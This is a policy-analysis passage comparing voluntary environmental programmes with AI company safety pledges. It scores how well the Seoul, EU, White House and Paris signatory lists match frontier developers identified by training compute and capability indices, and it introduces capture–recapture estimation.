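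Later researchers questioned how much of the fall the programme caused. An international treaty was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) reports that releases of those two fell by 86%, against 40% for the other 15. The 1988 baseline also let companies take credit for cuts they had made before the programme existed. Bi and Khanna cite a 2007 study that found no effect from the programme after accounting for those earlier cuts and the general downward trend.

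Two later studies used records of which factories had committed to the programme, and their results differ. In a 2008 conference draft, Bi and Khanna compared 1,033 committed factories with more than 11,000 others and found that the committed ones cut their releases at a 35% higher yearly rate. In the published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012), they again found faster cuts at participating factories, but a weaker effect when they analysed whole firms. Vidovic and Khanna studied 2,034 factories whose parent companies had all joined, compared those that had made their own commitment with those that had not, and found no effect.

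The choice of comparison group could explain much of this disagreement. Suppose a company joins and its head office tells all its factories, including those that never made a commitment, to cut releases by 30%. Factories belonging to other companies cut theirs by 20%. Bi and Khanna's comparison, which includes the outsiders, would show that participants did better. Vidovic and Khanna's comparison would show no difference, because the sister factories cut just as much. On the other hand, companies that join may be better run, in which case a comparison with outsiders would overstate the programme's effect. Both studies use statistical methods to reduce such problems, but neither can rule them out.

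*How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, a review in *Resources* of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, puts the effects of voluntary environmental programmes between zero and 28%, with the 33/50 programme's effect by far the largest. Energy and climate change programmes had effects below 10%, typically about 5%. Stronger incentives increased the number of companies that joined much more than the amount each one achieved.

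### Early and late joiners

The Climate Challenge was a voluntary agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry to limit greenhouse gases. The industry stated its motive in 1996, when the president of its main trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, told the press that utilities would continue their voluntary programmes while opposing government mandates.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities that produced 61% of American electricity. About half of the country's investor-owned utilities joined the programme. Early joiners helped negotiate it and signed at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995. Late joiners signed over the following four years. The researchers first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all, from factors such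 as its size, its state's politics and its past spending on pollution controls. They then tested whether those estimates predicted how much carbon dioxide the utility emitted per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

Early joiners reduced their emissions more than non-participants did, but late joiners did not, and participants as a whole did not differ significantly from non-participants. Early joiners had also spent more on pollution controls before the programme started, and faced more pressure from politicians and regulators.

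Delmas and Montes-Sancho infer that many late joiners wanted the reputation that came with membership without doing the work. By October 1996 the Department of Energy had announced large pledged cuts, so a utility that joined afterwards could expect the programme to look successful without its help. Utilities also risked bad publicity by staying out. A campaign group had put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters partly because it had not joined. There is less evidence on late joiners than on early ones, because only 18 of the 124 agreements came after the ceremony, although one agreement could cover several utilities.

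Bi and Khanna found much the same pattern in 33/50. Factories that joined in the first year made the largest cuts, while those that joined later made no significant extra reductions. King and Lenox found no similar change in Responsible Care, where firms that joined after 1990 resembled those already in it.

### When membership carries information

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash explain such differences by treating a voluntary programme as a club. Members do things the law does not require, and in return they share the programme's good name. One company's use of the name does not use it up, but the club can keep outsiders from claiming it. The value of the name depends on how much the club demands of its members and how well it checks that they deliver. Few companies join a club that demands a lot and checks strictly, and relaxing either the demands or the checks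 attracts more members but makes the name less meaningful.

Some invented numbers show how much the checks matter. Suppose 30% of the companies in an industry are careful, and 80% of those join a club. The chance that a member is careful then depends on how many careless companies also join.

| Share of careless companies that join | Chance that a member is careful |
|---|---|
| 5%, because strict checks keep most of them out | 87% |
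| 60%, because nobody checks | 36% |
| 90%, because they need the good name most | 28% |

In the last row, members are slightly less likely to be careful than a company picked at random (28% versus 30%). Responsible Care may have been this kind of programme in the 1990s, since dirtier firms were more likely to be members.

Potoski and Prakash tested the theory on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires an outside audit. In a 2005 study of more than 3,700 American facilities, they found that joining improved compliance with clean air law. Daniel Berliner and Prakash (2015) studied the United Nations Global Compact, whose members promise to respect principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Members report on their own progress and, unlike with ISO 14001, nobody verifies the reports. Using data on almost 3,000 American firms from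 2000 to 2010, Berliner and Prakash found that members did worse than non-members on the costly and fundamental aspects of human rights and environmental performance, and better only on superficial ones.

| Programme | Who checked performance | Penalty for falling short | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | The firm itself | Expulsion, never used | Members improved no faster than others |
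| 33/50 | Anyone, using compulsory public data | None | Disputed: a clear fall or no effect |
| Climate Challenge | The utility, with a government review of its reports | None | Only early joiners did better |
| Danish energy agreements | Verified energy audits | Repaying a tax rebate | Reductions of 2% to 8% |
| UN Global Compact | The firm itself | Removal for not reporting | Members did worse where improvement was costly |
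| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Loss of the certificate | Better compliance with clean air law |

The table mostly fits the theory, but 33/50 had no penalties and still provides some of the best evidence for a real effect. Compulsory public data may have partly served the purpose of an auditor, because any newspaper or campaign group could look up a participant's emissions. The Danish agreements also count against a simple version of the theory, because they carried a costly penalty but produced only modest reductions.

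King later reached a similar conclusion in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, arguing that effective programmes tend to use third parties to check compliance and rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. In 2002 the chemical industry answered his criticism of Responsible Care by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

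The Seoul commitments are a weak club by these standards, because each signatory sets its own thresholds and no outside body checks them. The EU Code is stronger, since the AI Office can fine a company that breaks the law behind it. Signing the Code should therefore be better evidence of how carefully a company works. It is not necessarily better evidence of capability, because a company can keep every promise that applies to it without building a frontier model.

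### How far the comparison with AI holds

The pollution studies cover hundreds or thousands of firms, while only 36 companies have signed any of the four main AI lists since 2024. Suppose ten AI companies sign a pledge and ten do not, and six signatories and four non-signatories then publish their safety tests. If signing made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 66% of the time.

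A suitable comparison group is also hard to find. Nearly all the leading American developers signed at Seoul, and the most prominent developers that didn't sign are Chinese. Any difference between the two groups could come from signing or from their different laws and customers.

Measuring results is harder still. King and Lenox used routine emissions partly because accidents are too rare to show much about a firm's performance. The Seoul commitments are mainly about rare and severe events, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, and AI has no equivalent of routine emissions for researchers to measure. They have to count documents and procedures instead, and a company can write a good document without becoming any safer.

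King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties an industry can impose on its members, which is one reason Responsible Care relied on embarrassment. AI companies that wanted to punish a rival for breaking a joint pledge would face the same limits.

### Scores for the White House commitments of 2023

Wang and colleagues made the first systematic check of whether companies kept an AI pledge. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. For each of the 480 judgements, two of the researchers separately searched for evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

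The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met four.

| Score | Signed in July 2023 | Signed in September 2023 | Signed in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI | | |
| 80% | Anthropic | | |
| 77% | Google | | |
| 73% | Microsoft | | |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta | | |
| 53% | | IBM | |
| 50% | | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | |
| 43% | | Cohere | |
| 37% | Inflection | Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | |
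| 13% | | | Apple |

(Wang and colleagues print 36.7% for Adobe, but their averages only work if Adobe scored 50%, so the table uses 50%.)

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Early joiners had a similar advantage in the Climate Challenge. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap between the July and September companies, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring. They suggest that the July companies' ordinary business was closer to what the commitments required.

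The gap probably has little to do with when companies signed. Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced models, and those six have the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, which is below the September average. The White House approached the biggest developers first, so signing early and being a big developer were nearly the same thing.

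Signatories did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic had disclosed a programme against threats from its own staff. A company that scored zero may still have security measures, since it may reasonably keep them secret. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

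The best result, 92% for watermarking and tracing AI-generated images and sound, is misleading in a different way. Half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound, and they received full marks because they had nothing to label. Inflection met 11 of the 30 indicators, and four of those 11 were about watermarking. If these four indicators are excluded, its score falls from 37% to 27%. Anthropic also met them only because it had nothing to label, but its score falls only from 80% to 77%. Promises that do not apply to a company can therefore raise its compliance score, as well as make the commitments easier for it to sign.

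Other indicators were almost as easy. Every company received credit for joining an information-sharing forum, because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Far fewer companies met the demanding indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested their models for every kind of risk the White House named.

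Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, so their results cannot show whether signing changed any company's behaviour. OpenAI might have done all 25 things without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future pledges report what they did differently as a result, which would help, though companies would be judging their own motives.

### Safety frameworks promised at Seoul

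One of the Seoul signatories' promises is much easier to check. Each said it would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that 12 companies had published one by December 2025 and eight of the 20 signatories had not.

According to METR's list of published policies, the 12 companies with a framework were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The remaining signatories were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

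Samsung is among the eight only if its policy on consumer products does not count as a framework. Counting it would raise the number of companies with frameworks from 12 to 13. IBM and Inflection may have failed to keep the promise because they had no frontier models for a framework to cover, but this is an inference.

Late signatories also did slightly worse on this measure. Ten of the 16 companies that signed in May 2024 had published a framework (63%), compared with two of the four that joined later (50%). If one more of the four had published a framework, the later group would have had the higher rate, so these figures do not support any conclusion about timing.

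Some companies had already adopted the kind of safety framework they promised at the summit. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, eight months before the summit, and OpenAI had adopted its own by the end of that year. Their frameworks can't be a result of signing, just as cuts made before 1991 could not be a result of the 33/50 programme. The frameworks from Naver and G42 are more likely to have resulted from signing, since both came after the summit and no law required them.

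The existence of a framework is also a poor guide to its contents. In February 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic removed from its policy a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, which was similar to one it had made at Seoul. Its stated reason was a collective action problem, meaning that pausing alone achieves little if rivals continue. Anthropic still has a framework, so a count of published frameworks would not change.

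### Do kept promises identify frontier developers?

The White House scores are an imperfect way to identify frontier developers. A cut-off at 60% would pick out Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all build large general-purpose models, but no cut-off can add companies that never signed, such as xAI or DeepSeek. The high scores may partly reflect company size, because large developers had the most to report and the most staff to write it up. Wang and colleagues also gave most Forum members credit for sharing information about risks through the Forum, which raised their scores.

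The Seoul frameworks are a harder test because the signatories come from more countries and vary more in capability. Keeping only the signatories with a framework would shorten the list from 20 companies to 12. Removing IBM, Inflection and Samsung would make the list more useful for counting frontier developers. But it would keep Naver and G42 and lose Zhipu and MiniMax, whose models scored well above Naver's on general capability tests by the end of 2025.

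A filter of this kind selects companies that do the paperwork they promised. It is a useful measure of diligence but not of capability, and the difference is clearest outside the United States. Zhang and colleagues report that a survey of 13 Chinese developers by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, found that only three had published the results of risk evaluations. Chinese companies may publish less for reasons unrelated to how good their models are, or even to how carefully they test them.

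The filter is also becoming less useful for American companies. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. A company that publishes a framework may therefore be keeping its promise or just obeying the law. Naver and G42 can still show diligence by publishing one, provided that neither law applies to them.

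### The White House accord's first deadline

The 2026 White House accord will soon provide another test, because its six signatories are due to have external auditors by the end of December. Researchers waited more than a year to score the 2023 commitments, but anyone will be able to ask in January whether each company has named an auditor.

Hiring an auditor is the kind of step club theorists recommend, but it is more like Responsible Care's management practices than an emissions target. A company could meet the deadline by paying a firm for a narrow audit and keeping the report private. The audits will be more informative if companies publish who chose the auditor, what the auditor examined and what it found.

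Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, offer a rough comparison. If all six signatories have auditors in January and neither Microsoft nor Amazon does, that will be reasonable evidence that the accord changed something. If Microsoft and Amazon hire auditors at about the same time, pressure from customers, insurers or regulators would be a more likely explanation.

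## How far the lists miss when checked against independent counts

The December audits may show whether six companies kept a promise, but not whether the White House accord includes the right companies. Checking that requires a reference list of companies compiled without looking at who signed.

The Seoul list has 20 names, including five from an illustrative set of eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

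precision = 5 ÷ 20 = 25%

recall = 5 ÷ 8 ≈ 63%

Three quarters of the Seoul signatories are outside the set of eight developers, and three of the eight, all Chinese, are missing from the list. The table makes the same comparison for the other lists. Its count of 22 signatories for the EU Code includes xAI, which signed the chapter on severe risks.

| List | Names | Names in the set of eight | Precision | Recall |
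|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 20 | 5 | 25% | 63% |
| EU Code | 22 | 4 | 18% | 50% |
| White House accord of 2026 | 6 | 5 | 83% | 63% |
| Paris Call | 10 | 2 | 20% | 25% |

These results are only as reliable as the choice of the eight developers, which so far is a guess at whom most people would name. Published data on training compute and measured capability can replace that guess.

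### Developers above 10^25 operations

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, searched for every public model whose training took at least 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It checked recent releases by companies with enough chips to train one, the top models on the main leaderboards and the most-downloaded open models. By mid-2025 it had found 33 models from 12 developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Mistral AI, Nvidia, Inflection AI, Zhipu, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table adds at least one more developer, Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Max of September 2025 took an estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

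Nine of these 13 developers signed at Seoul, so the list's precision rises to 45% and its recall to 69%. All six White House signatories are in the set, which gives that list a precision of 100% and a recall of 46%.

Once a developer crosses the threshold, it stays in the set permanently. Inflection no longer develops frontier models, but its older models still qualify it, so it counts as one of the nine correct names on the Seoul list.

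The line of 10^25 operations also excludes two companies that may since have crossed it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the line, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24. Both companies have released stronger models since. If those crossed the line, Seoul's recall would drop from 69% to 60%.

Many of the estimates are rough. The calculation is simple when a company publishes the size of its model and training data, but many companies publish neither, and for some of their models Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. A researcher with only the estimate would have added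 Alibaba to the set a year too early. The method is also somewhat circular, because models that do well on benchmarks get high compute estimates, so counting high-compute models this way is partly counting models with good benchmark scores.

### Developers above 10^26 operations

Very few developers are known to have passed the higher threshold of 10^26, which California uses. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above that threshold. xAI's later Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, is still the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. Anthropic is the only other developer with an estimate above the threshold, for Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI marks that estimate as speculative. It gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the true number could easily be below the threshold.

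A list of frontier developers that includes xAI and perhaps Anthropic, but not OpenAI or Google, is not believable. The list is short partly because OpenAI and Google do not publish their compute. Leading developers also seem to need less compute than outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

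The disclosure does not settle whether Anthropic as a company is above the line. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more. One such model would put Anthropic in the set. If there is none, and the guess about Claude Opus 4 was also too high, the set shrinks to xAI, which ranked sixth among developers in September 2026 by the measured capability of its best model.

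DeepSeek's V4-Pro scores slightly higher than Grok 4 on a general index of capability (149.2 against 146.9), although Grok 4 took about 50 times as many operations to train. V4-Pro came out nine months later, after better methods had reduced the computing needed for training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the big companies also use a great deal of computing on experiments to find good training recipes before they commit to a long run. A count of operations in the final run excludes those experiments.

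Total computing power might therefore be a better test than the size of one run. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five "leading AI developers" use (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI). Measured against these five, the White House accord has a recall of 100%, and Nvidia is the only wrong name. But Epoch AI chose which companies to estimate and didn't include every company above some level of compute. All five are also American, so the comparison can't show whether a list has left out Chinese developers.

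Kaplan's article is mainly about another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Lower loss generally means a stronger model, so a researcher could in principle rank developers by it, but "labs rarely share this kind of data", as Kaplan puts it. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves only in November and December 2026. A reference set built on loss would include only companies that chose to publish, so it would again be self-selected.

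### Developers within a year of the best model

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, giving more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most information. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so a gap in points converts into time:

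months behind = (best score − developer's score) ÷ 14 × 12

The table gives each developer's best model in the data of 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
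| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9.0 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 10.6 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 12.6 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 16.6 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 17.1 |

Ten developers are within a year of the leader, and six are within six months. The illustrative eight are a reasonable guess, because any margin between about six and a half months and just under nine includes exactly those companies.

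The one-year margin is the safer choice. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for each score, and the six-month cut-off (155.5 points) falls inside the intervals of Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, so small errors could move any of them in or out. Only Thinking Machines Lab and MiniMax have intervals that include the one-year cut-off (148.5 points), so the one-year set probably has between nine and 11 members.

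Some developers are missing from the index. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks. Seven of the 20 Seoul signatories have no score in the September data: Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection, Magic, Naver and Samsung. They probably belong outside the set, since Epoch AI concentrates on models that might be at the frontier. ByteDance is also missing, which is more worrying because it trained a model above 10^25 operations and has the chips to train more. If ByteDance belongs in the set, Seoul's recall falls from 60% to 55%.

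Developers can also tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open models do this more aggressively, which would inflate the scores of several of the Chinese developers. Subtracting three points from the scores of Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu would still leave all three within a year of the leader, so modest tuning does not change the set.

Newer scores have changed the order at the top. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 by late October, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The same companies lead a separate index, with Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third (Artificial Analysis,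 *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

Combining these scores with the September table would be risky. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change without anyone testing it again. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, two points below the October figure. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method on 4 November (*Our latest work*). The September data has the advantage of putting every developer on one scale on one date.

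An index like this depends mostly on models that outsiders can test. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's own charts include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November one is clearly stronger than Claude Fable 5.2. Measured against that model, most other developers would be further behind than they appear in the table, unless they are also holding back strong models.

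### How much the choice of set matters

Each cell of the table gives precision, then recall.

| Reference set | Seoul (20) | EU Code (22) | White House (6) | Paris Call (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative eight | 25%, 63% | 18%, 50% | 83%, 63% | 20%, 25% |
| Above 10^25 operations (13) | 45%, 69% | 23%, 38% | 100%, 46% | 30%, 23% |
| Above 10^26 operations (2) | 10%, 100% | 9%, 100% | 33%, 100% | 10%, 50% |
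| Within six months of the best (6) | 20%, 67% | 18%, 67% | 67%, 67% | 20%, 33% |
| Within a year of the best (10) | 30%, 60% | 18%, 40% | 83%, 50% | 20%, 20% |

Without the two-member set, which is too small to be useful, Seoul's recall stays between 60% and 69%. This is because every remaining version of the frontier includes the big American developers, which signed, and several Chinese developers, which did not. Seoul's precision varies more, from 20% to 45%, because a count of operations includes the signatories Inflection, Nvidia and Mistral, while a six-month capability test excludes them.

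Whichever set is used, more than half the names on the Seoul, EU and Paris lists are not in it. The White House accord always has the highest precision, which is unsurprising for a list of six names drawn from the guests at a lunch for the heads of large AI companies. But it misses at least half of the developers in the two largest sets.

The EU Code does worse than Seoul on both measures in most rows. Many of its extra names are small European firms, and Meta did not sign it. It matches Seoul's recall only on the 10^26 and six-month sets, neither of which includes Meta.

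### How the Seoul list has aged

Scoring a list from 2024 and 2025 against the developers of September 2026 is a little unfair to its compilers. The index also allows a check on earlier dates, by counting a developer if its best model at the time at least matched any developer's best model from a year before. For September 2026, this rule gives the same ten companies as the 14-point margin, although Thinking Machines Lab only just qualifies.

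| Date | Signatories | Developers that qualify | On the list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024, the summit | 16 | 3 | 3 | 19% | 100% |
| 7 February 2025, the last update | 20 | 9 | 7 | 35% | 78% |
| 1 September 2026 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 30% | 60% |

On the day of the summit, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a model that matched GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. All three signed, so the list had perfect recall, but this was easy with so few developers to include. The estimates for that period are also uncertain, and DeepSeek's model at the time was close enough to GPT-4 that DeepSeek might belong in the count.

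By February 2025, six more developers had passed GPT-4: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI. Four of them were on the Seoul list. Over the next 19 months, Moonshot, Thinking Machines Lab and Zhipu joined the leading group, while Microsoft and Mistral dropped out. Of the three newcomers, only Zhipu had signed.

The list's recall has fallen largely because new developers appeared after Britain stopped adding names, but its precision was low from the beginning. Inviting more companies would have improved recall, but could have improved precision only if most of those added were frontier developers.

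### When the errors cancel out

The Paris Call names ten companies. Eight of them are not among the eight developers in the illustrative set, and six of those developers are missing from the list. These errors partly cancel, so comparing only the totals would show an overcount of two.

The Paris Call lists ten companies and the one-year set also has ten developers, but only OpenAI and Anthropic are in both.

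| List | Wrong names | Missing names | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 14 | 4 | +10 |
| EU Code | 18 | 6 | +12 |
| White House accord of 2026 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Paris Call | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The Paris Call has the most accurate total of the four lists, but it has 16 errors when checked name by name, compared with six for the White House accord.

The accord's total also matches the six-month set's by coincidence. Both have six members, but they share only four. The accord includes Meta and Nvidia, while the six-month set includes Moonshot and Alibaba.

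Suppose a ministry uses the Paris Call to plan evaluations of every frontier developer's models. It would hire ten teams, which is the right number, but it would send one to the video specialist Synthesia, another to the image specialist Black Forest Labs, and none to Google or DeepSeek.

People are most tempted to rely on a matching total when they have no list of names to check it against. The match is also likely to be temporary. The Paris Call is open to new signatories, and one more start-up would raise its total to 11 without changing which frontier developers it includes.

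### Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral

Four companies have a reasonable claim to be frontier developers and fail at least one of the tests.

| Company | Model above 10^25 operations | Best score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10^25 | 143.1 (June 2026) |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | 142.5 (April 2026) |
| Microsoft | None found by mid-2025 | 131.0 (December 2024) |
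| Amazon | None found by mid-2025 | 123.9 (December 2024) |

Nvidia and Mistral meet the 10^25 FLOP compute threshold, but they are about 17 months behind the best models in capability. Both have recent scores, so the gap is probably real. If the frontier means the best models available, neither company counts as a frontier developer. A European regulator would treat them differently, because the presumption of systemic risk depends on compute rather than capability rank.

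The evidence on Microsoft and Amazon is much weaker. The newest model from either company in the September data is from December 2024, so the data can't show how far behind they are now. Both may have stronger models that Epoch AI couldn't score because they had too few benchmark results. Epoch AI also reviewed the releases of only seven companies exhaustively, including Microsoft but not Amazon.

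Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A government has good reason to count Microsoft and Amazon if it wants to know who could soon train a frontier model, or who runs the data centres where others train theirs, but neither reason makes them developers of frontier models today.

Adding these companies to the one-year set changes the scores considerably. Each cell again gives precision, then recall.

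| Reference set | Seoul | EU Code | White House | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year (10) | 30%, 60% | 18%, 40% | 83%, 50% | 20%, 20% |
| Plus Nvidia and Mistral (12) | 40%, 67% | 23%, 42% | 100%, 50% | 30%, 25% |
| Plus Microsoft and Amazon as well (14) | 50%, 71% | 32%, 50% | 100%, 43% | 40%, 29% |

Counting Nvidia, Mistral, Microsoft and Amazon as frontier developers improves the Seoul list most, raising its precision from 30% to 50%, because all four signed it. Resolving disputes about margins on the capability index could not raise it as much. The White House accord gains precision because Nvidia signed it, but loses recall because the other three did not.

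Anyone who wants a list to look accurate can therefore count borderline companies as frontier developers, and most of those choices would be easy to defend. The names of the companies counted should appear next to the percentage. Even on the most generous count, half of the Seoul signatories are not frontier developers.

### Counting companies that accept oversight

These mismatches would not matter to an organiser who wanted promises from companies rather than a count of developers. The European Commission wanted to help companies comply with the AI Act, and President Macron wanted independent evaluation and shared alerts about serious incidents. For these purposes, Fastweb and Synthesia belong on the lists because they agreed to commitments.

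The lists have better precision as counts of companies willing to accept oversight, almost by definition, because companies declare that willingness by signing. How much oversight they have accepted depends on the text. Stanciuc reports that the Paris Call signatories promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. The White House signatories agreed to outside auditors and regular meetings on standards. But according to Mascellino, Trump said that AI firms should police themselves, so a signature on that list shows that a company will accept an audit, not that it will accept government oversight.

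By Epoch AI's estimates, only five of the 22 signatories on the EU list have trained a model using more than 10^25 operations: Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The Code's safety chapter matters mainly to them. The other 17 have accepted rules on transparency and copyright, but a regulator can learn little from their signatures about who will submit to scrutiny of severe risks. The estimates are from 2025, so five may now be too low, as Microsoft or Amazon could have crossed the threshold since then.

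The lists are incomplete even as counts of companies willing to accept outside examination. The White House accord and the Paris Call together have 14 signatories that agreed to some form of it. Ten of the 14 (71%) signed the Paris Call and six (43%) signed the accord. These percentages are upper limits on the share of willing companies each list includes, because companies that nobody asked may be just as willing. The total of 14 also combines two different commitments, since an auditor hired by the company is less independent than an evaluator who answers to a public authority.

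## Whether lists can be corrected or combined into a better count

Epidemiologists estimate how many people have a disease from records that miss many patients, and economists estimate what people could earn from surveys in which only some of them have jobs. Similar methods might estimate the number of frontier AI developers from signatory lists, without testing anyone's models. We can check the results against measured capability. In September 2026, ten developers had a model within a year of the best, so a good method should produce a number near ten, and preferably the right names.

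### Merging the lists

The Seoul commitments, the EU Code (with xAI), the White House accord and the Paris Call together list 36 companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have signed all four. The number of frontier developers need not lie between 2 and 36.

Ten lies in that range, but that isn't guaranteed. The union, meaning every company on any list, gives a maximum only if every frontier developer has signed something, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Thinking Machines Lab have signed none of the four commitments. The union is still larger than ten because it includes 30 companies that aren't frontier developers and omits only four that are. The White House accord alone would give a "maximum" of six, which is too low.

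The number of companies on every list is a minimum count of frontier developers only if all of those companies are frontier developers. The Seoul list and the EU Code share nine names, including IBM and Cohere. Only six developers were within six months of the best model, so if that defines the frontier, "at least nine" would be false.

A compromise is to count only companies that have signed a minimum number of the four texts. The table compares the list produced by each minimum with the ten developers in the one-year set.

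| Texts signed | Companies | In the one-year set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 36 | 6 | 17% | 60% |
| At least 2 | 13 | 5 | 38% | 50% |
| At least 3 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 40% |
| All 4 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 20% |

Each extra signature required raises precision and lowers recall, and no row has both above 50%. Requiring three signatures keeps Cohere and drops Meta, because Cohere signs more often. Merging the lists does not raise recall either. The Seoul list alone has six of the ten developers, and the other three lists add 16 names but none of the remaining four developers.

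### Capture–recapture

Biologists have a way to estimate how many animals they have not seen. Suppose a biologist catches 40 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. A week later the biologist catches 50 fish and finds marks on ten. A fifth of the second catch is marked, so the 40 marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish, and the pond holds about 200. In general,

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m,

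where n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches and m is the overlap, the number of animals in both. The formula tends to overestimate when the catches are small, and it fails completely if the overlap is zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a version for small samples:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1.

Two lists of names can replace the two catches. *Hepatitis A surveillance* (Carmona, Vilaró and colleagues, 2018) applied Chapman's formula to hepatitis A cases in Catalonia. Doctors had reported 547 cases and laboratories 216, with 105 cases reported by both. The formula gives a total of 1,121 cases, which implies that 463 were reported by neither.

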